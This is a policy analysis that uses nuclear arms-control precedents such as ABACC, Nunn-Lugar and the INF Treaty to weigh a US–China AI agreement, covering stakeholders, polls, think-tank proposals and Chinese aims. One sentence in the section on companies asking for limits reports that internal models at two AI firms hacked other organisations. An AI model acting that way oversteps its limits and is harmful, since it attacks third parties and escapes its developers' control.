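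Argentina and Brazil both had military governments in the 1970s, and each secretly worked on enriching uranium. Neither built a bomb, but each worried that the other might. After civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

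The agency has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, and Argentina and Brazil share the cost. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations and join the agency for particular missions, so a small permanent staff can draw on many specialists. Under a separate agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the sites and draws its own conclusions.

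ABACC's inspections have continued through much political trouble. Brazil's Congress impeached presidents in 1992 and 2016, and Argentina went through five presidents in about two weeks during the economic crisis of 2001. In 2023 Argentines elected Javier Milei, who had publicly insulted Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The arrangement also protects things both countries value. Brazil keeps parts of its centrifuges behind screens, and inspectors check the uranium entering and leaving. Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency's stricter inspection rules. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to accept membership of a regional system like ABACC in place of the Protocol for some sensitive purchases. A government that closed ABACC would put its own nuclear industry at a disadvantage.

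Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped seeing each other as military threats by the time they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, and they were negotiating a common market. The agency helped them stay confident in each other, but it did not have to operate between countries preparing for war. The United States and China could copy its inspections more easily than they could copy that relationship.

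### Does political upheaval help or hurt?

Several of these agreements began soon after a political shock. North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, died three months before the Agreed Framework. The Nunn-Lugar programme followed a coup attempt, and serious talks with Iran followed Rouhani's election in 2013. Vaynman argues that agreements often follow such shocks.

In Vaynman's theory, "volatility" means a change that might alter a country's foreign policy, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest. It makes a rival less certain of its earlier opinion of that country. The theory requires only this doubt; the new leader doesn't have to be a reformer, and the rival doesn't have to trust them.

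When a government becomes less sure how a rival will behave, its response depends on what it expected before. Governments that expected each other to show restraint may have had no written agreement, because checking costs money. If they become less sure, they hedge with a formal agreement and light checks, such as reporting their own activities. Governments that expected cheating would have refused any agreement. If they begin to doubt that the other side would cheat, they may risk one, but only with intrusive inspections.

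An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 20 under an informal understanding, 12 with self-reporting and 2 with inspections. Self-reporting lowers the agreement's value by 0.5 and inspections lower it by 3. Having no agreement is worth zero.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal understanding | Self-reporting | Inspections | Best choice |
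|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 8.5 | 8.4 | 6.4 | Informal understanding |
| 80 per cent | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 | Self-reporting |
| 50 per cent | −5.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | Inspections |
| 10 per cent | −17.0 | −10.3 | −3.8 | No agreement |

A government whose confidence that its rival will cooperate falls from 95 to 80 per cent hedges, while one whose confidence rises from 10 to 50 per cent takes the risk of cooperating. Vaynman considers the INF Treaty a leading example of risk-taking. Mikhail Gorbachev's changes left American officials unsure of Soviet intentions, and the two sides agreed to unusually intrusive inspections.

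Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the study, tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes. Their effect on inspections depended on the two countries' past relations, as the theory predicts. The 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, extends the data back to 1713 and adds case studies, including one on the Iran deal.

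Many sceptics believe that political relations must improve first. At the symposium published by Trachtenberg, Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, argued that real reconciliation leads naturally to smaller arsenals but that the reverse is not true. On this view, arms control becomes possible only once relations are good enough that it is unimportant.

Vaynman and Dodge disagree about when rivals can sign an agreement. The INF Treaty is good evidence for Vaynman's view, because American officials were still arguing about Soviet intentions three months before the signing. But the treaty was easier to carry out once relations improved, and it collapsed after they worsened again. Dodge's view may therefore be better at explaining why agreements last than why rivals sign them.

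The theory and data are mainly about whether countries sign agreements and how much checking they include, and do not show that upheaval helps an agreement last. Political change can create an opening for an agreement and later close it, as elections in Iran and the United States did. If an agreement had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each change of government on either side, it would have a 41 per cent chance of surviving four changes. If support at home raised the chance to 95 per cent each time, the chance of surviving all four would be 81 per cent.

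Negotiators can therefore use an uncertain moment to sign an agreement, but they need something else to protect the agreement when the next uncertain moment comes. They may have little time to build that protection. Nunn and Lugar got their law through Congress within months of the Moscow coup, partly because both already had years of experience in arms control.

### What do the survivors have in common?

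ABACC, the Nunn-Lugar programme and the civil nuclear agreement lasted longest. Legislators had approved or created each one, so later governments inherited more than their predecessor's policy. Each also had a permanent agency to run it and an industry that would lose work or sales if it ended. The agreements that collapsed soonest usually lacked at least one of these supports. The laboratory exchanges, for example, had an agency but no law or strong industry to support them.

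Legal form seems less important than a simple comparison suggests. All three surviving arrangements had a binding legal basis, and the four without one lasted no more than about eight years. But governments find it easier to make a binding agreement when they already have broad support, so that support may explain both the legal form and the survival. Russia also stopped carrying out New START, and the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, though both treaties were binding.

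Yearly funding can weaken an agreement or strengthen it. It gave Congress a yearly chance to delay oil shipments to North Korea, but it kept members of Congress involved in Nunn-Lugar. The effect depended on whether members could see what the money had bought and whether their own party had a reason to keep funding the agreement.

These eight agreements cannot show which of the features matters most. Even if each of the table's five questions had only a yes-or-no answer, there would be 32 possible combinations, and eight cases could cover at most a quarter of them. The agreements are also well known and were chosen partly because of how they turned out. The longest-lasting ones mostly involved countries whose rivalry had eased, so friendlier relations could explain much of the pattern.

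A larger comparison, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, examines 22 cases since the First World War and finds that arms limits between great-power rivals were more likely to fail, particularly when the parties had not delegated work to a separate body. This supports giving some of the work to a joint agency, but 22 cases is still a small sample. Researchers could learn more by recording how long each agreement Vaynman studied lasted, who paid for it and who ran it.

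The most useful evidence comes from the pairs that faced the same political shock. The Republican Congress elected in 1994 kept Nunn-Lugar going but underfunded the Agreed Framework, and civil nuclear cooperation with China survived the Cox Report while the laboratory exchanges did not. These comparisons are imperfect too, because North Korea was more hostile than Russia and weapons laboratories were more sensitive than power stations. But they suggest that people at home with a reason to defend an agreement can make a real difference to whether it survives political attacks.

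The US–China AI dialogue has few such defenders so far. It has no law or budget of its own, and neither government has named a permanent office to run the incident channel. Congress could require a yearly public account of how often officials used the channel and what they learned. This would cost little and give the next administration evidence beyond its predecessor's word when it decides whether to continue the dialogue.

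## Who would back or block an AI agreement now?

Few of the American groups with a stake in AI object to talking with China, and several have asked for slower development. They disagree much more about advanced chips. Hawks in Congress want to keep the best chips out of China, and so does Anthropic, one of the companies most in favour of coordination with Beijing. Chinese AI firms want those chips more than almost anything else. A president might therefore have to promise tighter chip controls to win votes at home while promising China looser ones to get it to sign.

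The table infers each American group's position from its public statements, legal powers and interests.

| Group | What it wants | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | An American lead, good relations with Xi, no global rules | A signature, orders to departments, Republican votes |
| Treasury | Continued talks and trade | A channel to China's vice premier |
| Commerce | Tighter limits on chips, judging by its November rules | Chip licences and model testers |
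| China hawks in Congress | No advanced chips for China | Votes that would reassure colleagues |
| Supporters of a pause in Congress | A halt to the most powerful AI | Some votes, mostly from the left |
| Frontier AI companies | Rules that also bind their competitors | Access to models and data centres |
| Their employees | Government help in slowing down | Expertise and public pressure |
| Chip makers | Sales, including in China | Checks built into chips |
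| Armed forces | The best models, and secrecy | The endorsement senators expect from generals |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | From chip bans to a joint slowdown | Draft terms, testimony and polls |
| Voters | Human control of AI, without helping China | Political cover |

### A divided administration

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That does not rule out a deal with China alone. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account.

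Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue with Beijing, but on 8 September he rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that his objection depends on what China does, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind, though it admits that it might not.

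David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, would be harder to persuade because he objects to the rules themselves. He called the latest plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour large companies over start-ups. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs but the many firms building small custom models cannot. This argument is stronger against rules on testing and audits than against a limit on only the largest training runs, which would not affect those firms.

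Bessent had also spoken of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, after spying allegations involving the former chief executive of chip maker Nvidia. After Shenzhen, he played down those differences, telling CNBC that all officials would follow Trump's instructions. He also said in the interview, reported by AsiaOne, that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and only with a licence. The Commerce Department had just extended its restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent can discuss chips with Beijing, but Lutnick's department issues the licences, so only Trump could make a promise to ease the restrictions believable.

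### Congress pulls in two directions

In September, the companies' warnings met "political intransigence in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By early December, VandeHei and Allen had found no new law.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A poll in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) suggests the idea is popular. But the bill's sponsors could not convince nervous hawks that an agreement with China was safe.

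The hawks have concentrated on chips. In April Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, testified to the House committee on China. He compared supplying China with advanced chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). In written testimony, he argued that AI systems will soon begin to speed up their own improvement, and that the first country to reach this point may gain a lead no other can ever close.

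If Alperovitch is right, a secret Chinese violation of a training limit could be disastrous for the United States, so hawks would demand very strong verification. His argument also gives Beijing a reason to want a limit, because China has fewer advanced chips and is more likely to lose the race he describes.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require security mechanisms in high-performance chips before export, which might include regular location checks through a server. Exporters would have to report evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS questions whether such mechanisms can replace enforcement by officials. Cotton wants to stop smuggling, but chips that report their location would also help inspectors enforce a training limit. The bill would cover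 only exported chips, so it would give China no information about data centres in the United States.

### Companies that ask for limits

In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. The Center for American Progress counts more than 1,300 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Both companies had disclosed in July that their internal models had hacked other organisations. They paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

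On 30 November the heads of several companies repeated the request within hours of each other. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

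Amodei published the most detailed plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asks Congress for laws on risk assessment, audits and the speed of development. He still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He therefore wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety without relaxing export controls.

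Critics doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A leader does benefit if everyone slows down and keeps their relative positions. Amodei could still be right about the danger, and Anthropic has made some sacrifice by delaying the next model's initial training by six weeks, though a small one compared with the limits an agreement might require.

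AI companies' support matters because drug makers' opposition helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. But asking Congress for regulation is a much smaller commitment than opening a data centre to Chinese officials, so companies might agree to rules on testing and still oppose inspections.

A training cap could reduce demand for chip makers' products, but relief from export controls could reopen a large market to them. The armed forces would probably accept an incident channel readily because it would not limit their own models. They would find it much harder to accept a training cap that covered military data centres, and senators would notice if the generals stayed silent about it.

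### What voters say about China and AI

Americans worry more about controlling AI than about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

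People answer differently when pollsters make them choose between caution and staying ahead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful AI development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.

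A Politico poll found less agreement. In it, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

Direct cooperation with China is less popular. In May, YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) asked 1,068 adult citizens whether US companies "should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies". Ten per cent said they should, 53 per cent said they should not, and 36 per cent were unsure. More people, 39 per cent, supported sharing medical research, so many object to sharing AI in particular. Respondents were also more likely to want a closer relationship with China (35 per cent) than a more distant one (15 per cent).

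AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 55 per cent supported "international coordination" on AI and 26 per cent opposed it. A chart in the report labels the item "Coordinate with allies on standards", so this support may not extend to an agreement with China. In the same survey, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware for adversaries.

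American views of China in general have softened. Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, now support cooperation and engagement with China. But in a Brookings Institution survey, Democrats favoured cooperation while Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, 2026).

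None of these questions describes an agreement in which China slows down too. Most offer a choice between American safety and the American lead, a trade-off that a working agreement is supposed to reduce. It would be more useful to ask voters whether they support a limit on both countries' most powerful AI, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's data centres. Some people who oppose the United States slowing down alone might say yes. Others might accept the limit but reject the Chinese inspectors.

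### Talk, act in parallel or slow down together?

Washington think tanks have proposed different aims for the dialogue. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, would hold talks but sign nothing that limits American companies. It cites two treaties that hurt the countries that complied with them. The great powers spent a decade planning their fleets around the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, until Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving and began building without restriction. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history.

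R Street would instead use the talks to set up crisis channels and look for common ground on military AI. It worries that finance officials like Bessent will want impressive summit results and end up making binding promises. But its examples don't show that every limit must fail. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so its failure is as much a reason to include verification as a reason not to sign. And if the companies are right about the danger, talks that leave both countries racing do not address it.

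In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods. Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that improve safety far more than capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. The discussions would also show officials whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk, which would help them predict what it might do.

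This approach requires no treaty, inspectors or trust. But a government acting alone will delay only as long as it can risk in a race. Suppose each government would hold back a dangerous model for six months if its rival did the same, but for only one month otherwise. Parallel measures would produce a one-month delay, and the other five months would depend on a promise that each side could check. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now.

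The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to start discussing a joint slowdown. It argues that they need only a shared fear of losing control of AI, not mutual trust. Before the September talks it proposed five results, and the governments have achieved some of them:

| Proposed result | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| An emergency line for AI safety | Agreed, with few public details |
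| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A working group on slowing development | A general dialogue, but no announced group on pace |
| A commitment to publish research on controlling AI | None announced |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate accounts, with different wording |

The commitment to publish would be unusual because the think tank believes the United States might benefit even if China broke it. Chinese developers could build American safety methods into models that anyone can download. This works only if researchers can separate safety methods from methods that make models more capable, but many techniques do both.

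Hawks would object that discussing a slowdown before anyone can verify one would give China a chance to catch up while Americans hesitate. The Center for American Progress leaves the mechanism to future meetings, as the employees' letter did. That is reasonable for a first conversation, but it gives a senator nothing specific to vote on. The three proposals could follow one another, because crisis talks and exchanges of testing methods would give both governments some of the knowledge they need to judge whether a limit was possible. But the proposals conflict if officials treat the first stage as the most Washington should ever accept.

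### What Beijing wants

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control, and at a conference in Shanghai in July he called for shared rules and technical standards. In a post that analysts widely read as Beijing's terms for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to distinguish security threats from technological competition and to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies.

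The first condition is partly aimed at export controls, which Beijing regards as competition disguised as security. American officials would reply that a chip can serve both purposes. The second condition may be easier to meet. CCTV asked for third-party audits of American companies, and Illinois will require such audits for frontier models from January 2028. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly satisfied this condition, but that seems too generous while the administration's framework for reviewing new models remains secret.

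The think tank suggests that the Communist Party would want limits because it cares most about staying in power. It thinks the party probably fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one, because the party believes it can manage its own companies. This guess is plausible, but Chinese leaders could also talk about human control simply to appear responsible while their companies catch up.

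Chinese safety researchers are natural supporters of technical exchanges. Sheehan notes that they have much to learn because frontier safety research is newer in China than in the United States, and that Chinese regulators have practical experience to offer in return. Chinese safety researchers are less able than American researchers to put public pressure on their government.

Chinese industry has a simpler request, which is access to advanced chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the chip ban. Liang also said the restrictions force Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in 2025.

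Yet Bessent says that Chinese customers have ordered few H200s while China builds its own chips. If he is right, offering wider access to the H200 would win few concessions from Beijing, which would hold out for something better. Chinese companies would also watch for limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models are central to China's AI strategy, and the White House has accused Chinese developers of copying American models to build them.

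China's security services probably have the most to lose from inspections, since foreign officials would enter sites they protect. They might welcome warnings about rogue AI that could cause disorder in China, but oppose any agreement that let Americans search for it there. They might therefore support a channel for reporting AI incidents but oppose a limit on training.

### Who could vouch for an agreement?

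The theory of the ratification premium suggests that doubtful senators will look to a hawkish colleague who understands the subject. Cotton partly fits this description. He opposed renewing the civil nuclear agreement with China in 2015, and his chip bill deals with a technical problem that verification would also have to solve. If he said that inspectors could find a hidden cluster, Republicans would listen. But he has shown no sign that he would support an agreement, and his opposition would carry as much weight as his support.

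Amodei knows far more about AI, and *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he has said he has "a hawkish position on China". But he runs a company that an agreement would affect, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability. He could explain the danger to senators, but they would want someone without a stake in the outcome to confirm that the remedy was safe. Alperovitch is independent and has a record of defending chip controls, though he has no vote in the Senate.

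A president could offer hawks something like the Chip Security Act in return for their support. The location checks in such a law would make an agreement easier to verify, unlike extra data centres for the Pentagon. But Beijing might see the checks as another American restriction, especially if they applied only to chips in China. Negotiators could make the obligation mutual by asking both countries to report the locations of their own chips. American companies would then have to accept the same checks at home.

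AI companies would want something different in return for their support. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could therefore protect companies from antitrust lawsuits when they follow an agreed limit. Many companies would also like one federal rule in place of many state laws, but blocking state laws before Congress passes a federal one would be unpopular. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16 per cent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress does.

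Easing chip export controls is the most obvious concession to offer China and the most politically dangerous at home. Sheehan would not trade it for safety measures, because a government that adopts them reluctantly will not carry them out well. This argument is persuasive for testing, which requires sincere effort. It is weaker for a limit on training, because inspectors could count chips whatever the host's motives. But new chips would also let China break out of the limit faster, so Washington would need to know where they would go before allowing their sale. Lower tariffs would avoid that problem but would not give Chinese companies the computing power they want.

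### After the midterms

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so supporters of a pause will have to reintroduce theirs. The majority party in each house calls hearings, writes budgets and decides whether to bring an inspection law to a vote. Party control matters less for a treaty, which neither party can approve alone. If 17 of 50 Republican senators opposed Trump's agreement, he would need 34 votes from outside his party to reach the required 67.

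AI is not yet a settled party issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in September. Ortutay and Sanders found in October that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, and that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That gives Democrats a reason to demand more regulation, and some Republicans a reason to show that they take the risks seriously. It also gives Democrats who hope to use the issue against Trump less reason to cooperate with him.

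Trump cannot run again in 2028, so candidates in both parties will have to decide whether to defend his dialogue with Beijing. Republican candidates may compete to sound tougher on China than he did. A Democratic president might want an agreement more than Trump does, but would face the same doubts from hawks that Carter and Obama faced.
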